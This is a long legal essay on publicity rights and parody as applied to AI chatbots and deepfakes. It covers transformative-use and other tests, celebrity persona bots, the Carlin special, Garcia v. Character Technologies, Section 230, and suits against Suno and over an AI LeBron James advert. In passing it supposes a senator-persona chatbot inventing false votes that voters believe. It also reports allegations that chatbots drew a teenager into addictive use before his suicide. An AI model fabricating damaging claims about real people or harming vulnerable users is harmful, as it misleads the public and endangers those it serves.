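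Mosk borrowed the central idea from fair use. A court considers whether the artist has added enough to turn the work into "something more than a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". It does so roughly as follows:

1. The court decides whether the likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or the whole substance of it.
2. It compares the literal elements with the creative ones to see which predominate. It does not judge quality, so a vulgar cartoon can pass and a skilful portrait can fail.
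3. In a close case, it considers whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. If people buy it for the artist's creativity or reputation, the court may presume that it is protected. If they buy it for the celebrity, the artist can still win by showing a real transformation.

Saderup used his skill to draw accurate likenesses of the Three Stooges, and people bought the shirts because the Stooges were on them. Justice Mosk contrasted Saderup's drawings with Warhol's celebrity portraits, which he saw as ironic comments on fame.

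The comic books in the California Supreme Court's *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) were much less like portraits. DC's series about the gunslinger Jonah Hex included the villains Johnny and Edgar Autumn, half-human, half-worm creatures whom Hex and his companions shot dead. They had the long white hair and pale faces of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, and one wore a tall hat like Johnny Winter's. The Winters complained that DC had portrayed them as depraved and subhuman. The court unanimously found the comics protected, noting that a fan who wanted a picture of the Winters would be unlikely to accept these drawings as a substitute.

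The brothers had also argued that the comics were not a parody of them. A lower court agreed, although it thought DC might have been parodying its own hero. The California Supreme Court said the difference between parody and other forms of expression is "irrelevant" to its test. The result depends on whether the work is transformative, not on its genre or marketing. A satirist in California can therefore use a celebrity to joke about something else, provided the work changes the celebrity enough. By the same reasoning, a work that mocks its subject is not automatically protected.

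Video games exposed a weakness in the test. The rock band No Doubt licensed avatars of its members for the game *Band Hero*, then discovered that players could unlock them and make them perform other artists' songs. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court refused to dismiss the band's claim because the avatars were exact copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous, even if players could put the avatars on a stage in outer space.

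Two federal appeals courts extended this reasoning to college football video games in 2013. Ryan Hart had been a quarterback at Rutgers and Sam Keller at Arizona State. Electronic Arts' games did not use their names but matched details such as their shirt numbers, height and weight. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and in Keller's case, the judges ruled two to one for the players. The majorities reasoned that the avatars played football in stadiums, as the real players had, and that letting users edit an avatar's appearance did not transform the player's likeness. The dissenting judge in each case wanted to examine the game as a whole, including its commentary, crowds, graphics and thousands of other players, and saw each likeness as a small part of a large creative work.

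In Post and Rothman's view, the majority changed the test without acknowledging it. In *Winter*, the court had described both the altered characters and the larger story around them. In the football cases, the judges focused on whether the defendant had altered the plaintiff, which puts any realistic portrayal at a disadvantage. Applied consistently, this approach would count against every photographer. Its results are inconsistent even for drawings. Another federal appeals court protected a print of Tiger Woods winning the Masters golf tournament, although the artist had drawn Woods as literally as Saderup drew the Stooges.

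A joke can also fail the test. Hallmark sold a birthday card with Paris Hilton's photographed head on the body of a cartoon waitress, who warns a customer that a plate is hot. "That's hot" was Hilton's catchphrase, and she had once served fast food on her television show. In *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss her claim because the card resembled that episode too closely for the judges to call it transformative as a matter of law. Post and Rothman object that a plaintiff in a publicity case must always show that the audience recognised her, so the defence is worthless if recognition also defeats it. Parodists would suffer more than most, because a parody fails if the audience doesn't recognise its target.

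### Purpose and balancing

The Missouri Supreme Court considered another comic-book villain in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003), decided the same year as *Winter*. Todd McFarlane, the creator of *Spawn*, had named a Mafia boss Antonio "Tony Twist" Twistelli after Tony Twist, a hockey player known for fighting. The villain did not look like Twist, and the story had nothing to do with hockey. The court held that a work with both expressive and commercial purposes loses protection if it predominantly exploits the value of someone's identity. It found that the character was not a comment on Twist and that the name was mainly "a ploy to sell comic books". After a retrial, a jury awarded Twist $15 million.

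Under this predominant use test, having a target for the parody matters a good deal. If McFarlane had drawn the villain to ridicule violent hockey players, his defence would have been far stronger. In California he probably would not have needed that defence, because he took only a name and built a wholly different character around it.

Judges have little basis for deciding which purpose predominates. The majority in *Hart* rejected the test that asks them to do so as "subjective at best, arbitrary at worst", because it requires judges to act as art critics. Post and Rothman add that publishers commission biographies because famous subjects sell, though nobody considers a biography merchandise for that reason, and that Warhol may have picked his sitters because they would sell too.

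Other courts weigh the value of the speech directly against the harm to the plaintiff. *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996) is the clearest parody case among the publicity decisions. Cardtoons planned trading cards that caricatured active players. The cards used names such as "Treasury Bonds" for the highly paid Barry Bonds, and the backs carried jokes about the players' salaries and egos. The federal appeals court in Denver held that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute, which had no exception for parody, but that the First Amendment protected them.

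The court assessed each justification for the right separately. It considered the cards valuable as commentary on public figures and on a sport that had become very expensive. It found little harm, because players earn most of their money from playing, and losing a fee for parody cards would not discourage anybody from taking up baseball. An ordinary licensing market would not supply the cards either, because few celebrities sell permission to ridicule themselves. The right would therefore have served mainly to censor. This argument is persuasive for real mockery, but it depends on the work having a target, since a celebrity might well license a flattering imitation.

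Nobody knows in advance how a court will strike the balance, so a small publisher who receives a lawyer's letter may reasonably drop a parody before the case reaches a judge. In 2007, a federal appeals court used balancing to let a company run fantasy baseball games with players' real names and statistics. The case arose under the Missouri publicity law that Twist had relied on, but the court did not use the predominant use test.

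### The relatedness test and the joke used as a brand

Ginger Rogers sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian dancers known for imitating Rogers and Fred Astaire. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the federal appeals court in New York rejected her right-of-publicity claim, holding that a film's title may include a celebrity's name unless the name is "wholly unrelated" to the film or the title is a disguised advertisement for something else. It also rejected her false-endorsement claim, holding that trademark law does not apply to an artistic title unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or the title explicitly misleads people about its source or content.

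Defendants like the relatedness test because they seldom fail it. A parody always relates to the person it mocks, and a satire usually has some connection too. A defendant can fail by using a name purely for attention. The civil rights activist Rosa Parks sued over the OutKast song "Rosa Parks", and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that a jury could find the title unrelated to the lyrics. Post and Rothman prefer this test to Missouri's because judges only have to decide whether a reference contributes anything to a work, not how much. But a nearly perfect copy of an actor, inserted into a film without permission, would also pass the test, because it relates to the film.

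A defendant can pass the *Rogers* test on a trademark claim and still lose a right-of-publicity claim. On the day it ruled for Keller, the court rejected a false-endorsement claim by Jim Brown, a retired football star, over another Electronic Arts game. It found that his likeness was artistically relevant to the game and that nothing explicitly misled players. Brown then sued in state court for violation of his right of publicity and received $600,000 to end the case.

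The Supreme Court has since narrowed the *Rogers* test in trademark law. VIP Products sells "Bad Spaniels", a squeaking dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey, with a joke about dog mess in place of "Old No. 7". A lower court had applied *Rogers* because the toy was humorous. In *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023), the justices unanimously held that *Rogers* gives no special protection to a company that uses someone else's mark as a brand for its own goods. VIP had treated the Bad Spaniels name and design as its own trademarks, so the ordinary test for consumer confusion applied.

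The joke still matters when a court decides whether people are likely to be confused, because those who recognise ridicule are less likely to think that its target is behind it. In 2025 the trial judge in the Jack Daniel's case found that buyers were not likely to be confused, but still ruled that the toy unlawfully tarnished the whiskey's reputation. The Supreme Court left *Rogers* in place for titles and for references inside a work, so a singer who jokes about Taylor Swift in a lyric can still rely on it. A company that uses her name as the brand for a line of products probably cannot, even if the name is funny.

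### Biographical fiction

In 2017 the television series *Feud* dramatised the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played their friend Olivia de Havilland, who was alive at 101 and had not given permission. De Havilland sued over an invented interview and a line in which her character insults her sister. A trial judge allowed the case to proceed, partly because the programme's makers had tried to make her character as realistic as possible.

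The California appeals court reversed that ruling in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), holding that film-makers do not need consent to portray real people. A person "does not own history", the court wrote, whether she is a film star or unknown. It also found the series transformative, since de Havilland appeared for about 17 of its 392 minutes and her likeness was only one of its materials. This ruling is more generous than those in the football cases, even though Zeta-Jones played a film star in the setting where the public knew her. The difference is most likely because judges are more comfortable treating television drama as art than they are treating sports games as art.

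Other courts have protected films more directly. When an Army sergeant claimed that *The Hurt Locker* told his story, a federal appeals court held in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) that California could enforce its right of publicity against the film only for a compelling reason, the hardest standard to meet in free-speech law. The court distinguished him from people who had built commercial value in their identities. Oddly, a film-maker may therefore have a stronger defence against an ordinary soldier than against a movie star.

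Defending a claim successfully can take years. Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, sued the Lifetime channel in New York over a film about his crime and obtained an order stopping the broadcast. Lifetime got the order overturned but needed eight years of litigation to defeat the claim (Sheffner, 2026, *From Merchandise to Movies*).

### One avatar under six approaches

New York courts tend to look first at the medium of the work, an approach that *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) calls "medium-centric". The state's privacy statute covers only advertising and trade, so judges exclude fiction, satire, art and news from it. Defendants whose work falls into one of these categories don't have to show that they transformed the person's likeness. A New York appeals court ruled that *Grand Theft Auto V* was protected because it had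 a story, characters and dialogue. In 2019 another New York judge declined to treat the basketball game *NBA 2K18* as fiction because its users supply much of the plot.

The table applies these approaches to one example. A company sells a basketball game containing an accurate avatar of a famous player who has not consented. The avatar plays basketball, and users can change its appearance or move it to another team. The first result closely follows decided cases, and the rest are predictions.

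| Approach | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative use, judged by the likeness | Infringes | He does what he is famous for, in the usual setting |
| Transformative use, judged by the whole game | Protected | He is one ingredient among many |
| Predominant use | Probably infringes | His fame attracts buyers, and the game makes no comment on him |
| Balancing | Uncertain | The game has expressive value, but he loses a fee that such companies commonly pay |
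| Relatedness | Protected | A basketball player is relevant to a basketball game |
| New York's medium approach | Depends on the game | A scripted story helps the company; open-ended play does not |

If the designers gave the player an enormous head and had him argue with the referee after every play, the company would have a stronger defense under nearly all of these approaches. Caricature transforms the player's likeness, comments on him and makes the game less of a substitute for a licensed one. Courts disagree most about accurate imitation, which AI systems now produce easily.

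### The dispute over realistic replicas

Preminger and Kugler argue that existing protection for expressive works is too broad for deepfakes, meaning synthetic video or audio that convincingly shows a person doing or saying something they never did. Courts developed that protection around actors in make-up, drawings and clumsy avatars. Unlike those imitations, a good deepfake can be mistaken for the real person and used by a studio in the person's place.

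They also think the transformative use test wrongly favours film-makers who put a replica of an actor into a new story, because the added dialogue, scenery and plot make the likeness appear transformed. Studios pay actors because they want to build stories around them, and the added creativity doesn't help the actor who has lost the job. They are more worried about New York's approach, because a court that classifies a film as fiction might let the studio use the replica without the actor's consent.

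For realistic replicas, Preminger and Kugler propose that courts consider whether a reasonable viewer would think the footage was genuine or authorised, and whether people are normally paid for that kind of use. In their example, a fan video that puts Jerry Seinfeld into a scene from *Pulp Fiction* would be protected because he loses no money and viewers know he was not in the film. A studio that cast a replica of him in a new action film would need his permission because he would lose a fee and audiences would assume he had agreed.

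Preminger and Kugler's proposal works well for replacement actors. Political satire is harder, as two of their examples show. In one set of videos, synthetic versions of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama squabble over video games. These would easily pass California's current test, since none of them is known for gaming. Another video shows Mark Zuckerberg in a fake television interview, boasting that he controls billions of people's stolen data. This satire is more pointed, but Preminger and Kugler think a California court might not find it transformative, because Zuckerberg really does give interviews about data. On that reading, a satirist who stays close to the target's actual behaviour would have a weaker defence.

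Their test might not protect that video, because a hurried viewer might believe a deadpan fake interview. They partly accept this limitation, arguing that a fabricated scene of police brutalising Trump is useful commentary only if people know it was staged. They also concede that a replica of a sitting president giving a civics lesson might require a licence. Such a requirement would considerably restrict speech about a major public figure, and many free-speech lawyers would reject it.

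Sheffner argues that the right of publicity should apply only to advertising and merchandise, not to films, books or songs. He works for the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, but was writing for himself. In his view, a law that forbids the use of particular faces and voices regulates the content of speech, so courts should presume it unconstitutional unless it is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. He also values exemptions clear enough for a writer to apply without a lawyer. If a defence takes years in court to establish, he argues, the threat of a lawsuit will deter people from speaking even if the defence always succeeds. Porco's case supports this argument.

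Sheffner overstates how settled the law was. Courts have usually protected films about real people, but plaintiffs did well in *Doe*, *No Doubt* and the football cases, even though the works at issue were not advertisements. He is closer to his opponents on living performers than his general position suggests. He allows that protecting actors and singers from replicas that take their work could be a compelling interest, but sees no equivalent interest for the dead, because they no longer need to earn a living.

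Post and Rothman trace much of the confusion to courts treating the right of publicity as one thing. They separate four interests a plaintiff may be defending: a performance, the commercial value of an identity, control over how others use it, and dignity. They also sort the defendant's speech into three categories. Public discourse covers art, news, comedy and other contributions to public opinion. Commercial speech is mainly advertising. Commodities are products, such as mugs, that courts see as contributing nothing to public discussion. The First Amendment protects speakers most in public discourse and hardly at all when they are selling commodities.

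Parody is normally part of public discourse, where most of a celebrity's claims would fail under Post and Rothman's scheme. She could not sue over the parodist's profit from her fame, damage to her brand or loss of control over her image. If people wrongly believed that she took part, she could sue only if the confusion was serious or the parodist had explicitly misled them. To sue over an insult to her dignity, she would have to show roughly what Falwell had to show, a deliberate or reckless falsehood. A claim over a copied performance could succeed even in public discourse, as Zacchini's did, but Post and Rothman would allow exceptions like those in copyright law, including one for parody.

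Courts sometimes treat degrading sexual material as a purely private matter, even when a news outlet publishes it. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won a publicity claim on that basis against the website Gawker, which had posted a recording of him having sex. A sexual imitation of a celebrity might therefore lose protection that a merely cruel one would keep, although this is hard to reconcile with *Hustler*.

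The scheme explains the cases better than any single test, but it leaves courts with the difficulty of classifying each use. One New York court treated a poster of the model Christie Brinkley as merchandise. Another treated a photograph of a stranger in the street as art, although the photographer was asking at least $20,000 for it. Post and Rothman admit that no mechanical rule separates merchandise from art. Rothman has argued elsewhere that returning the right to its origins in privacy law would help limit it. Lemley (2019) agrees with her that the right has grown too broad but doubts that this would help, because the early privacy right was itself a kind of property right and came with little protection for speech.

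Preminger and Kugler, like Post and Rothman, would allow a claim over a replica that seriously deceives people about whether the person took part. They disagree about replicas that deceive nobody, such as a synthetic Seinfeld in a film whose opening titles say he was not involved. Preminger and Kugler would still count his lost fee as a harm. Post and Rothman would not let him claim that fee merely because the studio had profited from his fame. Under their approach, he would have to persuade a court that the studio had taken his performance, which would be difficult because he had not given one.

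## Applying the tests to a chatbot, and deciding who is liable

A court deciding whether an AI persona is a protected parody would probably ask who the joke is about, what the maker added to the person's likeness, and what is being sold. The table gives the answers for four hypothetical personas, all made without permission.

| Persona | Target of the joke | Added to the likeness | For sale |
|---|---|---|---|
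| A senator who exaggerates his own record | The senator | Absurd boasts | Access to the platform, or nothing |
| A flirtatious pop singer | Nobody | Flirtation that any character could supply | The singer's company |
| A well-known doctor who gives advice | Nobody | Machine-written advice | The doctor's authority |
| A dead comedian with new material | Usually current events | New jokes in his old manner | A performance |

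The senator's bot has the best defence. Suppose he once voted against money for school lunches, and the bot boasts in his cloned voice that he personally takes sandwiches from children. The joke has to imitate him to work, and Souter justified parody in *Campbell* on that ground. No senator would license such a joke, so a right to forbid it would mainly be used for censorship, as the *Cardtoons* court reasoned about parody baseball cards. A California judge who compared only the cloned voice with the original might hesitate to accept the defence, but the exaggeration ought to count as a creative element.

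Replies that are not exaggerated enough are more dangerous. A language model told to play a heartless senator might invent a vote to close a particular hospital. That would not come across as a joke, and a voter might believe it. The senator could sue for libel, but as a public figure he would have to prove that the falsehood was knowing or reckless. That standard is hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody at the company read the sentence before the voter did. He would probably need to show that the company knew the bot was inventing votes and left it running.

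The flirtatious singer resembles the Meta bots that Lemley discussed in a short comment to Reuters, in which he doubted that they added anything entirely new to the stars' images. Meta could argue that the flirtation is new. The defendants in *No Doubt* and the football cases lost because their avatars did what had made the real people famous, but a Taylor Swift bot that invites strangers onto her tour bus is doing something she is not famous for.

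That answer is weak because the new material has so little to do with her. The Meta employee who built the Swift bots also built a dominatrix and a character called "Lisa @ The Library". A user could presumably have had much the same conversation with either, so the Swift bots' extra attraction was Swift herself. Under *Comedy III*, a court in a close case considers whether a work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame, and here it almost certainly did. The photorealistic pictures resemble Saderup's accurate drawings even more closely. Offering the bots for free would not help Meta much in California, where the common-law claim covers any advantage to the defendant.

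Lemley is therefore probably right, although a bot can flirt and still be a parody. For example, a Swift bot that started planning a break-up album in its second message would at least be mocking her public image. Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA told Reuters that high-profile artists could sue Meta under existing state laws, and Anne Hathaway's spokesman said she was considering her response.

The doctor's bot has no parody defence because it isn't meant as a joke. A subscriber who asks it about chest pain wants the doctor's judgment but gets a language model's output. Angwin makes a similar complaint in her suit against Grammarly's owner. A company may report what a doctor has published, as any journalist may, but it takes a greater risk when its software speaks as her and makes up recommendations. The company might still win under the relatedness test, because a doctor's name is relevant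 to medical advice. The doctor would have to persuade the court that the name was a disguised advertisement for the service. If the bot instead imitated a television doctor and prescribed the same vitamin pill for every complaint, including a broken leg, the company could make a serious parody argument.

### The dead comedian: Main Sequence v. Dudesy

In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, a comedy special that imitated the voice of Carlin, a stand-up comedian who died in 2008. The podcast presented the special as the work of an AI program, and Carlin's estate sued in federal court in California the same month.

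According to *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024), the estate alleged that the defendants fed five decades of Carlin's routines into the program, generated a script from them, and had a soundalike voice perform it. The estate also alleged that they promoted the special with AI-generated pictures of Carlin and used it to earn advertising revenue and to sell merchandise and subscriptions to a paid service, Dudesy+.

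A spokesperson for the defendants then claimed that AI had not written the jokes after all, which might have helped against the copyright claim. Husch Blackwell's *Federal lawsuit targets NIL in connection with artificial intelligence* notes that the spokesperson did not say whether AI had generated the voice, and that the podcast's hosts had called the imitation "very close" on air. Copyright does not cover the sound of a person's voice, so the estate needed the right of publicity for its claim over the voice.

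The special used Carlin to comment on events since his death, which makes it satire rather than a parody of him. A California court following *Winter* would ignore the distinction between satire and parody and ask whether the show had transformed him. The jokes were new, but the show presented an accurate copy of Carlin performing stand-up comedy, and the band in *No Doubt* won on similar facts.

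Section 3344.1, California's statute on the personality rights of dead people, was a bigger obstacle for the estate. When the estate sued, the statute exempted plays, books, radio programmes and "audiovisual" works, as well as advertisements for them. A comedy special on YouTube fits that description fairly well. The estate also sued under California's common law, but the state's supreme court had held in 1979, in a case about the *Dracula* actor Bela Lugosi, that the common-law right ends at death.

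No judge decided these points because the parties settled, as *Courts and Legislators Address the Right of Publicity* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) reported in late April. The defendants agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's voice or image again without the estate's approval. The estate thus got most of what it could have hoped for from a trial, even though it might well have lost its publicity claim.

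A Carlin chatbot would have been harder to fit within the exemption. Someone who asks it for a routine about parking tickets gets a few paragraphs of text, or a minute of audio, generated for that request. A judge would have to stretch "audiovisual work" to cover that, and "play" or "book" fit no better.

### Persona, conversation or reply

A judge could have watched the Carlin special from beginning to end, just as the judges in *Winter* could read the comics, but a chatbot has no finished version to review. The senator's bot may mock him in one reply and explain his tax policy in a straight imitation in the next, and some users may never see a joke. A court therefore has to decide what it is testing before it applies any of the tests.

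A court could judge each reply separately. Defamation law works roughly this way, since the plaintiff has to identify a false statement, and a single intimate picture can do harm whatever its context. But parody is seldom recognizable from isolated excerpts. An impressionist needs straight lines to set up the absurd ones, and a judge who saw only the straight lines would find mere impersonation. A court also couldn't examine every reply a popular bot had produced.

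A whole conversation is closer to what an audience would recognise as a performance, but the user writes half of it. A witty user might provoke the flirtatious Swift bot into a sharp parody that its maker never planned, and another user might just ask the satirical senator for help with a tax return. A company's liability should not depend on how funny its users are. In the football cases, the judges gave Electronic Arts no credit for changes that players could make to the avatars, and a chatbot company should not expect much credit for its users' jokes either.

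For a publicity claim, it makes most sense to judge the persona, because the maker uses Swift's identity by offering a bot under her name and picture, even before anyone chats with it. A court could look at the instructions, the profile page, the advertising and a fair sample of conversations. The sample matters because the model may rarely produce the mockery described in its instructions. There is no settled rule on how much mockery would be enough.

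Some chatbots have set modes that can be tested separately. The chatbot tool Forever Voices gave its AI Taylor Swift several, including writing a song together, discussing her lyrics, learning a language and receiving a personal greeting. In BCLP's *Partner quoted in Wall Street Journal*, the lawyer Erik Kahn said his gut feeling was that the bot's introduction went too far. He thought the language lessons and greetings might also violate Swift's publicity rights. A discussion of her lyrics is at least about her work, but a Spanish lesson has no evident reason to involve her other than her popularity.

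The choice also affects what a court should order. If the senator's bot is mostly parody but sometimes makes up votes he never cast, he might lose his publicity claim over the persona but win a libel claim over particular replies. Ordering the company to delete the bot would then suppress a good deal of lawful mockery, much more than ordering it to stop the bot from making up votes, if the company is able to do that.

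### Who is speaking

The First Amendment protects speech, so a company that relies on it has to explain why a chatbot's output is speech and whose speech it is. The senator's bot involves a creator who wrote the instructions, a company whose model generated the words and a user whose question prompted them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American case on this question, although it involved fictional characters and no publicity claim.

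Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son, who was 14, had become addicted to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and that the defendants were responsible for his suicide. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because the bots' words were speech that users had a right to receive.

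In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted only part of that argument. She let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the bots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the bots to video game characters and to people on social media, and Conway replied that such comparisons help only if the defendants explain how the bots are similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

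In a footnote, Conway added that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own, citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1983 decision about a talking cat named Blackie. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia had also used the decision. Garcia argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate, and that the defendants "cannot have it both ways" by attributing speech to something that is not a person. The company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced.

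Free-speech lawyers criticized the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who the speaker was.

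Goldman also suspects that the defendants avoided that question on purpose. By relying on the users' right to listen, they avoided admitting to publishing anything and could still deny being publishers if someone later sued for defamation. But he thinks they gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments, because a company has free-speech rights of its own. He is persuasive on both points. Conway had only postponed the decision, though, and a fuller explanation from the defendants might have changed her mind.

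Conway did not have to return to the question, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. They had no automatic right to appeal her ruling before trial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes agreements "in principle" with several families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or show good cause to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway's order does not bind other courts, and it leaves the status of chatbot output open.

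A parody bot may be easier to defend than the *Game of Thrones* characters. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court asked whether an audience could reasonably perceive a parody, which doesn't require proof of the author's intent. Under that test, a machine-written joke about a senator could be a parody even though no person wrote it. But a company that defends the joke as its own expression will find it hard to deny responsibility for the invented hospital vote in the bot's next reply.

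### Section 230

The company would like to disown that reply because Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libellous video on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover material that the service helped to create, because Congress defined the provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

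A platform that calls a chatbot's output its own protected expression has therefore largely given up its Section 230 defense. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, and courts had long applied Section 230 to services that do this. But that August, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to hold in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. A chatbot company has a weaker case than TikTok, since its model composes the words instead of choosing among other people's videos.

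Publicity claims are harder to decide than libel claims. Under a 2008 appeals court ruling about a flatmate-finding website, a service loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The company's model wrote the sentence that would be unlawful in a libel suit over the hospital vote. In a publicity suit over a Swift bot, the unlawful part is arguably the choice of Swift, which a user made, so the platform could argue that it runs whatever character people describe.

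That argument has some force when a user has supplied the name, the picture and thousands of words of instructions, but less when the user typed only a name and the model supplied everything that made the imitation recognisable. In *Garcia*, Conway had to accept for the time being an allegation that custom characters on Character.AI rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The argument fails completely for the Swift bots that Meta's employee built, because nobody outside the company provided anything.

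Even a platform that meets this requirement may not be immune, because Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that phrase includes a state's right of publicity.

*Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) favours the platforms. Perfect 10 published pictures of nude models and had acquired the models' publicity rights. It sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites using such pictures without permission. The appeals court for California and its neighbours held that "intellectual property" in Section 230 means only federal intellectual property. It reasoned that an internet company would otherwise have to worry about every state's differing laws at once.

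In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed. A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a local television presenter, and the picture later appeared in online advertisements, including one on Facebook for a dating service. By two votes to one, the court let her sue Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The majority saw no reason to read "any law" as "any federal law", particularly as Congress had written "federal" or "state" elsewhere in Section 230 when it meant only one. It also relied on *Zacchini*'s comparison of the right of publicity to patents and copyrights.

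The reading in *Hepp* fits the words more naturally, but the practical argument for *CCBill* is stronger because state laws differ so widely. Given this split, Swift might defeat a Section 230 defence in Philadelphia but lose to it in San Francisco, and both Meta and Character.AI have their headquarters in California. Her position would be different again in New York, where a federal trial judge held in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023) that claims under sections 50 and 51 concern privacy, not intellectual property, so Section 230 protected online retailers that had displayed a model's picture. A false endorsement claim probably avoids the split because it arises under federal trademark law, but Swift would then have to prove likely confusion.

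### Whom to sue

The person chatting with a persona is seldom worth suing. Someone who flirts privately with a Swift bot has not used her identity commercially, and if he posts the funniest replies online, he has a reasonable free-speech defence. The bot's creator is more exposed to liability because he chose the celebrity and wrote the instructions. But most creators earn nothing from their bots, which makes a claim harder in states that limit the right of publicity to advertising and trade, and few could pay substantial damages. A business that uses the persona to sell something is a better target, and Oetken's warning to Lovo's customers about their own liability would apply to it.

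A platform such as Character.AI runs the model, attracts the audience and has money, so a celebrity would usually start there despite Section 230.

Suing a company further up the supply chain is harder. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and provided the specialised computing power that Character.AI could not have existed without. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, because Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much meaning into a model's words. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it.

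Those product-liability theories do not transfer easily to publicity law. The supplier of a general-purpose model has not obviously "used" Swift's identity just because a customer asks the model to imitate her. The supplier is more likely to be liable if it advertises the model's ability to imitate her, or if the tool does little else. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act has separate rules for tools.

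Several musicians and rights owners are now testing the point against Suno, whose software generates songs on request. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts, accusing the company of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The Borg are aliens in *Star Trek* who absorb individuals into a collective.

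On 6 November 2026, the owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in federal court in northern California. They accuse the company of copyright infringement and of violating Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects a person's voice against unauthorised imitation (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples and want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists and that it screens uploaded audio and lyrics.

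If Suno's filter works as described, the company can argue that it tries to prevent imitation and that any resemblance comes from users who evade its rules. The plaintiffs' recordings may undermine that defence. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) reports their allegation that Suno lets users generate songs imitating Presley's distinctive voice. A filter that blocks his name but not his voice would do little to protect his heirs.

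Eminem's music publisher sued Suno separately in California. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that both suits include claims about voice, image and likeness, and that the plaintiffs want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) describes the Eminem suit as one for copyright infringement, and *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds the voice claim only in Presley's. So and Hetzscholdt are probably right, because a publisher normally owns rights in songs, not in the rapper's voice. Both California suits were about a month old in early December 2026, and everything in them is still an allegation.

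Advertisers are the easiest defendants. On 17 November 2026, the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, the company behind a betting-research app called Bron, which is also his nickname, in federal court in Manhattan. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports that he also sued its founders, Anish Gupta and Marc Zoghby. He alleges that an advertisement showed an AI-generated double of him browsing the app in a locker room, with his voice, his tattoos and his number 23 shirt.

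James claims that the advertisement falsely suggested that he endorsed the app and that he might bet on his own league's games, which the league's rules prohibit. He normally charges tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement and has an exclusive agreement with the prediction market Polymarket. He wants damages, the defendants' earnings from using his name, and an order to stop them from using it.

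PlayVision removed the advertisement after James's lawyers sent a letter on 5 November, but by then reposts had helped it reach about a million views. Gupta also promised to rename the app, but it still had its old name when James sued. The lawyers suspect that the founders wanted a dispute for the publicity. An Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News on 1 December includes no response from the company to the suit.

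PlayVision could call the advertisement a joke, but like Samsung's robot in *White*, the joke would use a celebrity's identity to draw attention to something else for sale. The app's name weakens that defense further, because under *Jack Daniel's*, a joke used as a brand gets no special protection.

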